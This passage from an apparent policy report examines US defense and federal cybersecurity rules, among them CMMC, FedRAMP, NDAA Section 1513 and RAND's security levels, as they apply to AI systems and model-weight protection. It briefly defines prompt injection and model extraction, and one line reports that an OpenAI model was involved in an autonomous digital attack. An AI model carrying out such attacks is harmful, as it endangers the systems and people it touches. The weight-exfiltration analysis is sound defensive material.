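Duffey argued that the pause would keep companies in the defense supply chain "who would otherwise be forced out of the market". GAO's March report also found that the standards might prove too difficult and costly for some small firms. *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), submitted to the department as comments by a trade association, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, points to the shortage of assessors and to rising prices. Losing suppliers can also be a security problem if the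 department ends up dependent on one factory for a part.

At a conference in September, Davies raised the more fundamental objection that an assessment shows how a firm was doing on one day, while its security changes constantly. She also said that CMMC did not mention how to make a manufacturing line resilient to cyberattacks. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) quotes her as saying that "compliance doesn't equal security". The Opexus case supports her point, since the firm held a federal certification on the day Muneeb Akhter deleted the databases. But a self-assessment also describes a firm on one day, and the person who fills it in has an interest in the result.

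Katie Arrington's *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) argues that now is the wrong time to loosen the standard. She helped create CMMC and later served as the department's chief information officer, so she is defending her own program. The Cyber AB told the department that there is "absolutely no substitute" for outside assessments, though it would lose much of its purpose without them.

Evidence from contractors supports this. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault 2026) reports that self-assessment scores reached a record high in August 2026 even as contractors doubted them. MeriTalk's *Study* reports that firms claimed better compliance and spent more on security, but had less confidence that their scores matched how they actually operated. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs 2026) covers surveys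 by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which both sell security services to contractors and so benefit from a finding that contractors need help. Still, companies rarely admit in a survey that a figure they have certified to the government may be wrong.

Some companies with a stake in assessments have proposed compromises. Redspin, which carries out assessments, praises the pause in *Reforming CMMC RFI* but recommends keeping independent checks for the riskiest data. PreVeil wants large companies to keep using outside assessors and small ones to upload evidence for the 56 most important requirements, which the department's scoring already weights at 5 or 3 points. It also wants real penalties for false statements.

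Sorting firms by risk would also suit the limited number of assessors. They could assess about 4,000 firms in each three-year cycle at the average pace since early 2025, or about 11,000 at the faster pace of mid-2026. Both figures are far short of 100,000 firms, but either would probably cover every firm that holds the weights of a sensitive model or has administrator rights on a military AI system. The department could then rely on self-assessment for lower-risk firms, such as a bolt supplier that holds a few CUI drawings.

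### The task force's findings

The 60 days ended on September 11. Two days earlier, Davies had said that staff were still reading the more than 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments. The responses ran to over 10,000 pages, and she said that people, not AI, were reading them. More than half of the respondents favored the pause and some reform, but this is weak evidence about the pause's merits, because firms that find the program expensive have the strongest reason to respond. Assessors asked how the department would prove that contractors were following the rules, and Davies acknowledged that this was unresolved.

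Davies had earlier promised to publish the task force's report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). On October 27, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the program's long-standing problems.

One of these problems is the department's inconsistent marking of CUI, which the chief information officer's office acknowledged had caused trouble for suppliers. A contractor that cannot tell which files are CUI must either protect everything, which is expensive, or guess. The request for comments also included a question about which of the 110 requirements reduce risk the most, and Jenner & Block took this as a sign that the department was considering a shorter list.

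### Section 1513: the same system for AI

The defense policy act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, includes a section on AI security. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the department to develop a security framework for AI and then change its purchasing rules so that contractors have to follow it. The framework should build on CMMC and other existing rules as far as possible. Six months before the department suspended outside assessments, the law firm Crowell & Moring asked whether Section 1513 meant that contractors were about to get a "CMMC for AI".

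Section 1513 covers any AI system that the department acquires, along with the components used to develop and deploy it. These include source code, model weights, training data, details of the methods, and the software for testing whether the system is trustworthy. The current rules apply only to computers that handle certain government information. Section 1513 could extend them to a developer's own servers because of what the company made, even if those servers had never held a government document.

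The rules would bind any firm that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under a contract "or other agreement" with the department. That phrase matters for cases like the Army's battlefield network, where Anduril's prototype award was an other transaction agreement, not an ordinary contract. The definition of a covered firm includes cloud hosts and integrators but does not mention subcontractors, so a developer whose model reaches the military only through an integrator would be bound only if the new rules flow down to subcontractors. Claude reached some defense users this way, through Palantir's platform.

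Under Section 1513, the top security tier is for the most capable AI systems, where attackers have the most to gain. It must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the networks the government uses for intelligence, military command and classified work. This is a much higher standard than SP 800-171. The framework must also cover insider threats, data poisoning, tampering, theft and continuous monitoring. Davies later said CMMC lacked this kind of monitoring.

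#### The cost-benefit test

The department must weigh any slowdown in AI development and deployment against the reduction in security risks. It must also tailor the requirements to each company's part in the work, so a company that stores weights would face different rules from one that only writes the application.

A simplified calculation shows how the test might work. Suppose a measure costs $20 million, including the delay it causes, and cuts the yearly chance that someone steals a model's weights from 5% to 2%. If the theft would cause $1 billion in damage, the expected benefit in one year is

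0.03 × $1,000,000,000 = $30,000,000,

and the measure is worth its cost. If the model only predicts when trucks need spare parts and its theft would cause $50 million in damage, the benefit is $1.5 million, and the measure is a waste.

The test's result depends mostly on the estimated damage, which nobody can measure in advance. The cost of delay is much easier to document, and the contractors who would bear it will be able to make their case, since the law requires the department to consult industry. The test therefore risks favoring weak rules for the systems whose theft would be worst. The requirement for protection close to that of national security systems should limit this risk, but it applies only to the top tier, and the department decides which systems belong there.

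#### No deadline, and two reports

Congress set no deadline for finishing the framework or changing the purchasing rules; the framework only has to include its own timeline. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that CMMC also took years to finalize after Congress provided for it in the fiscal 2020 defense act. If AI rules took as long to reach contracts as CMMC did after its start in 2019, they would arrive around the end of 2031. They would also depend on a certification program that the department is still redesigning.

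The law did set a date for news of progress. The department had 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to update the congressional defense committees on Section 1513. Section 1512 of the same act gave it the same 180 days to adopt a security policy for its own AI systems. According to U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the policy must deal with several threats specific to AI, among them:

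- model extraction, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to copy it;
- prompt injection, in which text that the model reads contains hidden instructions;
- serialization attacks, in which a saved model file contains code that runs when someone loads it.

Section 1512 also required a report by August 31 on how well the department secures its AI and where the gaps are.

Public sources do not show whether the department met either deadline. An August opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, described the August report as still due in three weeks. Both documents go to congressional committees, and the law does not require the department to publish them, so it may have delivered them without any public sign. A contractor planning its security cannot rely on either document and has no official indication of when AI rules will apply to it.

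The policy around the law has changed since it passed. According to the same article, an executive order of June 2 rejected the idea that AI security requires a new licensing system, and the suspension of CMMC followed six weeks later. Neither repeals Section 1513, but both make the department less likely to hurry to impose new duties on AI firms. Another part of the act requires the head of the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). This guidance may come sooner than rules, but firms would be free to ignore it.

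### What SP 800-171 leaves out

Until the AI framework exists, SP 800-171 is the main standard for a defense contractor's own network, though NIST did not design it for AI security. NIST started from the measures federal agencies use for systems where a breach would cause serious but not catastrophic harm, then removed those that did not directly protect confidentiality. The result suits a company that holds drawings, test results and emails.

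A firm must apply it to model weights only if they count as CUI. A commercial model's weights belong to its developer, and the government did not create them, so they may fall outside the rules even when the model runs on a military contract. The case for protecting weights is stronger if an integrator has trained them further on CUI, but a program office would have to decide that they qualify and mark them. It is also unclear whether the records that Schemata exposed count as CUI.

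If the rules do apply, they help against some thefts far more than others.

| Threat to the weights | What SP 800-171 offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider with a stolen password | Multifactor login, limits on access, logs | Little |
| An administrator who copies the file | Staff screening, control of removable drives, logs | A second person's approval and a cap on outgoing data |
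| Someone who reads the weights from a running machine | Encryption in transit and protection of stored files | Protection of data while the chip is using it |
| Tampering with weights or training data | Malware scans and control of changes to systems | A comparison with an approved copy and checks on where the data came from |
| Imitation of the model from its answers | Nothing specific | Limits on requests and a search for suspicious patterns |

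The scoring adds to the problem, because the requirement to protect stored CUI, which firms usually meet by encrypting it, is worth only one point. A firm that failed only this requirement would score 109 and could still qualify for conditional status. The low point value is defensible for office documents, because an intruder who logs in as an employee sees the decrypted files anyway. But a single unencrypted backup disk could contain all of a model's weights.

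Level 3 is closer to what weights need, because it adds 24 requirements from SP 800-172, a companion publication about skilled and patient attackers. Firms at this level must search their networks for hidden intruders, run a security operations center, commission simulated attacks and verify that their most important software is unaltered. But the department left out SP 800-172's requirement that two people approve critical operations, which is the measure most likely to stop a lone engineer from copying the weights. Level 3 is now suspended as well, and even if it were in force, it would fall short of SL5, RAND's grade for protection against the most capable states.

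A program office can close these gaps without waiting for Section 1513. The July instructions that Jenner & Block describes restrict which CMMC assessments the office may demand, but they do not mention other security terms. The office could state in the contract that the weights are sensitive whether or not they are CUI, and require two-person approval and a cap on outgoing data, which SP 800-171 lacks. It could then test the cap by trying to copy out a dummy file the size of the weights.

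## Checking cloud hosts: FedRAMP and defense impact levels

CMMC covers the computers that a defense contractor runs itself. When agencies and contractors rent computers from a cloud host, they rely on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to check the host. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency, runs FedRAMP. The Obama administration created it in 2011 because each agency had been vetting the same cloud services separately, sometimes interpreting the same requirements differently. Agencies can now reuse a single review, so a mistake in that review affects every agency that relies on it.

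### From security plan to certificate

A provider first chooses a class based on how much harm a breach of its service could do. In June 2026 FedRAMP replaced its Low, Moderate and High levels with four classes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Each of the three upper classes has a baseline, a minimum list of controls from NIST's catalog for federal systems, SP 800-53. A control is a single safeguard, such as closing the accounts of people who leave. The counts come from FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation*.

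| Class | Former level | Controls in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A | None (new entry class) | No full baseline; a recent outside audit and a short list of FedRAMP rules |
| B | Low | 156 |
| C | Moderate | 323 |
| D | High | 410 |

The same presentation describes a lighter version of Low in which assessors test only 66 controls and the provider vouches for the other 90.

On the older route, known as Rev5 after the fifth revision of NIST's catalog, certification with an agency's sponsorship works as follows:

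1. The provider writes down how it meets each control.
2. It hires an independent assessor, recognized by FedRAMP, to test the service.
3. The sponsoring agency reviews the results and signs an authorization to operate.
4. FedRAMP reviews the whole package and lists the service as certified on its public Marketplace.
5. The provider keeps scanning for flaws, reports regularly to its customers and undergoes a new independent assessment every year.

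FedRAMP (2026) requires the assessment in step 2 to be no more than three months old when the provider applies, although an assessor may update one that is up to nine months old. Step 4 used to cause long delays, but FedRAMP (2025) told its board in December 2025 that it was processing these packages faster than its 30-day target.

FedRAMP adopted the word "certification" in 2026 to avoid confusion with an authorization to operate, which only an agency can give. Each agency that uses a certified service still has to accept the remaining risk. FedRAMP's *Rev 5 baselines have been approved and released* (2023) explains that the baselines also leave out controls for managing an agency's overall security program, because those remain the agency's job. Edwards (2026) reports in *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* that Veterans Affairs told vendors in July 2026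 they do not need a certificate to win a cloud contract. An agency can therefore choose a supplier before FedRAMP has finished checking it.

### Who pays the assessor

The provider pays the assessor, as defense contractors do under CMMC. A former GSA official told the news organization ProPublica that this was like a restaurant hiring its own health inspector. Assessors are accredited, though, and could lose their accreditation by approving bad systems. Companies also pay their own financial auditors. Still, an assessor who reports a client's problems risks losing the client.

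One case suggests that assessors may hold such news back from their official reports. In 2026 ProPublica described FedRAMP's review of GCC High, Microsoft's email and office software for sensitive government data. According to a former reviewer, the assessors Coalfire and Kratos told FedRAMP in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft. They used a private channel that FedRAMP encouraged for criticism assessors did not want to raise with clients or put in reports. Kratos says it stands by its official assessment.

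FedRAMP had the same difficulty. It asked Microsoft for diagrams, starting with the email service, that showed where data is encrypted as it moves between servers. Reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams, but that Microsoft's never had enough detail. Microsoft replied that there was no standard for drawing them and that it had provided comprehensive documentation. In late 2024 the reviewers reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, with a warning to agencies, largely because so many already used it.

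ProPublica does not report any data theft resulting from the missing diagrams. The case does show how FedRAMP lost its power to refuse. The Justice Department had approved GCC High in early 2020, and the rules let other agencies adopt it during the review. After nearly five years, a refusal would have forced several departments to move their email.

Prosecutors can bring charges if a provider's staff lie about security. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee who allegedly misled agencies about whether the company's cloud platform met FedRAMP's standards. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which prosecutors did not charge, says it reported the matter itself.

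### The faster 20x route

On the Rev5 route, much of the evidence is written description. The newer route, 20x, relies on Key Security Indicators, which are results the provider must demonstrate, such as restricting network traffic or managing accounts automatically. The provider needs at least two automated methods of checking each indicator for Class C, and four for Class D. Providers on the 20x route do not need an agency sponsor.

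Providers still need an independent assessor for Classes B, C and D. FedRAMP tells assessors to check, on the live service, whether the provider did what it documented and whether that produces the intended result. A program that compared active accounts with the staff list every hour would help answer the second question. It would have flagged the account that Opexus left open when it dismissed Muneeb Akhter, but perhaps too late, because he started deleting databases within minutes.

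FedRAMP opened 20x to all providers on June 25, 2026, as its *Propelling Change* (2026) announced, and began taking applications for Classes B and C on August 31. By early November, the AI search company Perplexity had earned the first Class C certificate under the full rules, according to Will's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (2026). GSA and the Department of Agriculture can now use Perplexity's service. Seven services held Class A certificates, about 25 more held Class B or C certificates from the pilot phase, and nearly 100 other products had started the process.

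No cloud service has yet earned a 20x certificate in Class D, which covers the most sensitive unclassified data. FedScoop reported that FedRAMP planned a pilot for the first half of fiscal 2027 (October 2026 through March 2027). FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, and plans to retire existing Rev5 authorizations by the end of 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*.

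#### AI services at the front of the queue

In August 2025 GSA said it would give priority under 20x to conversational AI assistants for routine use by federal staff. According to FedRAMP (2026), the second pilot ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and was open only to firms that had passed the first pilot, AI services with this priority, and a few tools that FedRAMP needed urgently. The second pilot received 14 qualifying submissions. OpenAI's ChatGPT now has a Class C pilot certificate, Google's Gemini for Government has a Class B pilot certificate, and at least one Anthropic product is in process.

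AI companies received priority but not a separate set of security tests. The required indicators depend on the class, so a chatbot and a payroll program in Class C must meet the same ones.

FedRAMP has had to speed up with fewer people. Its budget fell from $22 million to $11 million in fiscal 2025, and it had 28 employees left after losing about 50, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025). In the same year it completed a record 144 authorizations. People who have worked for FedRAMP told ProPublica that it is now little more than a rubber stamp. GSA says the program has stronger oversight than in 2020.

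FedRAMP wants to certify thousands of services. If 28 people each work 220 days a year and do nothing but oversee 2,000 services, each service gets

28 × 220 / 2,000 ≈ 3 days of attention a year.

Automated evidence is the only realistic way to oversee that many services with so few people. It works best for machine-readable settings and much less well for judgments such as whether a maintenance worker understands the commands they are typing.

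### Defense impact levels and the models on offer

The Defense Department's cloud security guide sets further requirements for clouds that hold the department's data. The department's IT agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), reviews each provider's security plan. Impact levels 4 and 5 (IL4 and IL5) cover unclassified data that can directly support military operations. Intelligence agencies approve systems above IL6, for top secret data, under their own rules.

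Companies and the department had announced these frontier models for defense use by early 2026:

| Level | Models | Host or integrator |
|---|---|---|
| IL5 | Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama | Amazon's GovCloud |
| IL5 | OpenAI's GPT models | Microsoft's Azure Government |
| IL5 | Google's Gemini, with xAI's Grok and ChatGPT announced later | GenAI.mil, the department's own AI portal |
| IL6 | Claude | Palantir, on Amazon's cloud |
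| IL6 and top secret | OpenAI's GPT models | Microsoft's classified clouds |

Such lists go out of date quickly, because an approval may cover only particular models in a particular cloud. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which also puts both Claude entries in doubt.

Congress wants these approvals to come faster. According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 1521 of the fiscal 2026 defense act sets mandatory timelines for officials who authorize cloud services.

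An impact level describes the sensitivity of the department's data, not the value of the model. An IL5 host has to meet the same requirements whether it stores a maintenance schedule or the weights of a powerful model. If the department used the same model only on public documents, the model could run on a cloud with weaker protection, even though a stolen copy would be just as dangerous.

### One chatbot on a certified cloud

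Suppose an integrator builds the disability claims assistant on a certified Class C cloud and uses a model that the host offers as a certified service. The integrator can inherit many of the 323 controls. If the host fully covers 130 of them, the integrator must do at least part of the work for the other 193, or about 60%. The numbers are assumed, but the split follows the same pattern in any such system. All the controls below are on FedRAMP's Class C list.

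| Control | What the host supplies | What the integrator must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access to the machines | Everything | Nothing |
| Encryption of stored data | The encryption | Decisions on who may use the keys |
| Repair of known flaws | Patches for its own services | Patches for the application and its software libraries |
| Closing accounts when people leave | Its own staff's accounts | The accounts of its engineers and subcontractors |
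| Separation of information | Walls between the host's customers | Walls between users inside the application |
| Watching for covert copying of data | Tools and traffic records | Someone to act on them |

Schemata's fault was in the right-hand column of the table's fifth row. The course manuals were in Amazon's storage, and nothing suggests that Amazon's own protections failed.

Some integrators inherit even more. In June 2026 the AI company Vannevar obtained authorization at the High level through a partnership with Knox Systems (Edwards, 2026, *Vannevar Earns FedRAMP High Authorization for AI-Driven Tech*). Sharing an authorized platform can give a small firm better protection than it could build alone. But anyone who takes over the platform's control plane may reach every firm on it, as could have happened at Cloud One.

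Even with every control in place, the agency would not know three important things about the model.

**Who may export the weights?** In this example the host stores the weights, so the integrator has only model access. The Class C list includes least privilege and a log of what administrators do. Neither that list nor the access controls for Class D include dual authorization, a control in NIST's catalog that requires two people to approve a sensitive action. A host could therefore let 200 engineers read the weights and still pass, if it could justify each one's access.

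The list of controls requires providers to test and document changes and to run integrity checks that help reveal tampering. It has no control for how the model's answers change when the provider openly replaces the model. In August 2026, OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, which FedRAMP had already authorized. According to Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, this was weeks after one of the models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack. The authorization covers the service, and the provider can change the model inside it. An integrator that tested its claims assistant on the old model has to test it again on the new one.

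The audit log controls are meant to ensure that providers keep enough records for long enough to investigate an incident, but they set no maximum retention period. A provider that follows them carefully may store years of prompts containing medical details, unless the contract sets a deletion date and limits who may read the log.

The agency can ask the host and the integrator these questions before its official signs the authorization to operate. Afterward, it may be seeking answers about a system it can no longer do without, as FedRAMP was with GCC High.

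### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that engineers in China had helped to maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems belonged to Microsoft and held IL4 and IL5 data. The department requires people who handle such data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft worked around the rule by having Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, enter the engineers' commands:

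1. An engineer in China takes on a maintenance request.
2. An escort in the United States joins the engineer in an online meeting.
3. The engineer briefly describes the job and sends the commands.
4. The escort copies the commands into the government's cloud.

The protection depended on the escort understanding the commands. An advertisement by Insight Global, a staffing firm that supplied escorts, offered pay from $18 an hour. It listed a secret-level clearance as the main requirement and technical skill as desirable. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort said. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that escorts would not notice a harmful script with a harmless-sounding name.

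Microsoft chose this system largely because of cost. Indy Crowley, the manager who presented it to officials, said the department had raised the possibility of hiring Americans to maintain the cloud directly. He argued that the labor costs would make moving to the cloud too expensive for the government.

Microsoft said that its workers abroad had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that an internal process reviewed requests for safety. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president, said that audit logs and other safeguards left minimal risk. Erickson thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems. ProPublica found no proof that any of them had attacked the government, but such proof would be hard to find if the only person watching could not understand the commands.

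The rules already covered this problem. Under NIST's guidelines, maintenance staff without the right clearance must have "technically qualified" escorts, and FedRAMP's Class C list includes NIST's control on maintenance by people without appropriate access. The failure was in checking whether the escorts met the requirement.

#### What the security plan disclosed

Microsoft said it had disclosed the escorts to the government. ProPublica obtained the security plan the company submitted to the Defense Department in February 2025. A section headed "Escorted Access", about two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan, explains that a screened operator accompanies any unscreened staff who need access.

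The plan does not mention China or foreign engineers, or that escorts might work for a staffing company. Microsoft's claim is therefore true of the escorting but not of the facts that made it dangerous. Microsoft did not answer ProPublica's questions about the omissions.

DISA accepted the plan. John Sherman, the department's chief information officer under President Biden, had not known about the practice and called it a case of "not asking the perfect question to the vendor". But a reviewer who read that unscreened people were working on IL5 systems could simply have asked who they were and where they were located.

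The outside assessor did not close the gap either. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, which it paid to do annual assessments, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos did not say whether its assessors knew that the unscreened staff could include foreigners.

#### The Pentagon's response

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the department's cloud in July 2025, soon after the report. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an investigation, a new outside audit and a letter of concern to the company over a "breach of trust", according to ProPublica. The letter was milder than a cure notice, which can lead to the end of a contract.

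ProPublica reported that the department changed its cloud security guide in September. Only staff from "non-adversarial countries" may now work on its cloud systems, and their escorts must understand the technology. Providers must log the identities of the escort and the engineer, the engineer's country, and the commands they ran. The new rules are looser than Hegseth's earlier statement that no foreign engineer should ever maintain defense systems.

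In December Congress put the ban into the fiscal 2026 defense act. Section 1692 covers direct and indirect access by citizens of foreign countries of concern, according to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*. ProPublica lists those countries as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The law also required the department to brief the defense committees by June 1, 2026, and then every year for three years. The department did not respond when ProPublica asked in December 2025 about the status of the investigation and the audit. Neither appears to have produced public findings since.

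The new logs will help only if someone with the right skills reads them. One escort at Insight Global, whose team had about 50 people, spoke of dozens of requests a week from China. Suppose a similar team now handles 24 foreign requests a week, and a specialist needs half an hour to check the commands from each one. A year's work comes to

24 × 52 × 0.5 = 624 hours,

or about 16 weeks of one person's time. That is a small cost for systems of this importance, but a later review can only limit the damage. A specialist who approves the commands beforehand can prevent it.

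The ban also leaves other agencies to make their own rules. Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used similar escorts for its general government cloud, whose users included the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. Microsoft has suggested that it would stop using engineers in China for those departments too.

No public account connects the escorts with AI models. But an engineer who wanted to steal weights through an escort would need only a copy command, which could look like a routine backup, though a skilled escort might ask where the copy was going.

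### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST is working on the missing AI controls. An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalog to one kind of system by adding controls, dropping others and explaining how to apply the rest. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes five planned uses:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as a chatbot;
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI;
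- running a single AI agent;
- running several agents together;
- security for AI developers.

The project explicitly covers model weights, training data and configuration settings. For the claims assistant, the first overlay would address the integrator's choices and the fifth would address the developer's.

NIST published a concept paper for the project in August 2025 and aimed to release the first draft for public comment early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for predictive AI, with comments due in February. In October 2026 it renamed the project, following an executive order that tells agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The project's page still lists no public draft, about a year after the target date.

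Agencies could adopt a finished overlay quickly, because they already use the catalog it is based on. But NIST describes the overlays as guidelines, so a cloud host would have to follow them only if FedRAMP, an agency or a contract required it.

### GSA's proposed AI clause

On March 6, 2026, GSA proposed a clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, for the contracts through which agencies buy commercial products. It would apply when a contractor supplies AI to the government and when it uses AI to do the work, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026). Its wording also covered commercial AI providers that support the contractor. This would help in the case of the claims assistant, where the agency has a contract with the integrator but perhaps none with the model's developer.

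BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* describes a clause that would have required contractors to report cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and allowed GSA to test their systems. The clause would also have given the government a license to use the AI for any lawful government purpose. The Pentagon had demanded similar terms from Anthropic. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the clause would have overridden the seller's license terms, so a developer could not have kept its usual restrictions on use.

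Contractors first had two weeks to comment. GSA then extended the deadline to April 3 and postponed the clause to a later update of its contracts, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). On June 17, GSA published a revised version limited to large language models that process government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new draft pulls back from the sweeping license, protects trade secrets, and gives a contractor written notice and a chance to fix a problem before GSA ends the contract for cause.

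GSA also held a listening session on the revised clause, according to Alston & Bird, but does not appear to have adopted the clause. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) says the clause would impose substantial obligations if GSA finalized it. Because the clause protects government data, it has more to do with the assistant's prompts than with theft of the developer's weights.

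## Protecting model weights: security levels, the SL5 draft and outside audits

Neither CMMC nor FedRAMP has rules specific to model weights. The closest equivalent is RAND's scale of security levels, from SL1 to SL5. The scale fits government work poorly because, from SL3 upward, RAND would give third parties no access to the weights, and an integrator that runs a developer's model on its own machines is a third party.

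### RAND's five levels

To build the scale, RAND (2024) interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to an armed break-in, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. It sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill and matched a security level to each group. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

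| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, a log of who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, encrypted; outside testing |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard; two people to approve sensitive code |
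| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | A hardware limit on outgoing data; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network or in sealed hardware |

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies. It offered its lists of measures as a guide, not as a standard for certifying firms.

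RAND builds its security levels partly from existing government standards. SL3 includes the measures in SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 3, and SL4 includes those in FedRAMP High. A defense contractor with a perfect CMMC score of 110 would therefore meet only part of SL3, the level meant to protect against criminals and disgruntled employees.

### Where developers stand

Developers do not publish their security levels. In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart (2025, *Security*) estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which wants companies to do more, so she has a stake in how far behind they appear. Her estimate is also now 18 months old. She said some researchers still kept weights on laptops, which RAND rules out at SL2.

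Anthropic has described its own measures in more detail. In the same month as that talk, it announced more than 100 security controls for its new model, Claude Opus 4, including two-person approval for access to the weights and "preliminary" limits on data leaving the systems that hold them. The company aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which roughly corresponds to RAND's SL3.

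Anthropic's standard did not fully match RAND's SL3, and the difference matters for contractors. RAND includes insiders in SL3, but a May 14, 2025, change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets Anthropic's security duties (Anthropic, 2023), removed sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the standard's scope. An integrator's engineer with administrator rights poses the same risk as an insider.

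Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy now requires protection against insiders and recommends that the whole industry guard against them, up to and including the chief executive, naming RAND's SL4. That recommendation does not show that Anthropic itself has reached SL4.

### The SL5 draft standard

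The SL5 Task Force brings together AI companies, data center operators, chip makers and security officials, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. In March 2026 it published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. It adapts the SP 800-53 catalog, as do the AI overlays that NIST has yet to release.

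The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, up to $1 billion, and a state's existing spying network. The main customer is an AI company close to automating its own research, whose models a rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage.

The outermost defense is a network with no connection to the outside world. It can join several buildings over lines that are encrypted twice, by devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic. Staff use the network only in hardened rooms that follow the rules for US intelligence facilities, with no wireless devices and usually no windows.

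The weights are kept deeper inside, in what the draft calls weight enclaves. An enclave contains the few systems that must read the weights, such as those that train the model or produce its answers. It runs only cryptographically signed software that has passed testing, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Each enclave stays within one building and has no network link to any other enclave. Hardware at its boundary limits how fast data can leave, and anything too large to send at that rate must travel on encrypted physical media.

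The rules for people are just as strict:

- Dual authorization applies to operations on the weights, and one of the two people must be a weight custodian, the highest of five staff tiers.
- The company screens everyone with a form modeled on the government's questionnaire for security clearances. In the top two tiers it also interviews the applicant and references.
- Only custodians may enter the secure rooms unescorted, and always in pairs. Everyone else, vendors included, needs a custodian as escort, and the company logs what they do.
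- Security requirements flow down from prime contractors to subcontractors, and the company must also examine its suppliers' suppliers, down to the fifth tier.

If custodians know the systems they guard, the third rule would have prevented Microsoft's arrangement, in which escorts hired mainly for their clearances typed commands they did not understand. The fourth would not cover free software like the library behind the Mercor breach, because its maintainers are not subcontractors.

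### How a cap on outgoing data works

The cap exploits the size of the weights. A file of 2 terabytes contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, copying it takes

1.6 × 10^13 / 10^9 = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours.

At 1 megabit per second, it takes

1.6 × 10^13 / 10^6 = 16,000,000 seconds ≈ 185 days.

An intruder could finish the first copy overnight, but would have to go unnoticed for half a year to finish the second.

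But a thief may not need the whole file. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and RAND notes that models still work fairly well with 4. A thief could copy out a 4-bit version, which is a quarter of the size, in 46 days. Many models also consist of parts that handle different questions, and RAND warns that perhaps 25% of the weights could give a thief dangerous capabilities. Copying out a quarter of the 4-bit version would take less than 12 days. RAND therefore advises planners to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file's size.

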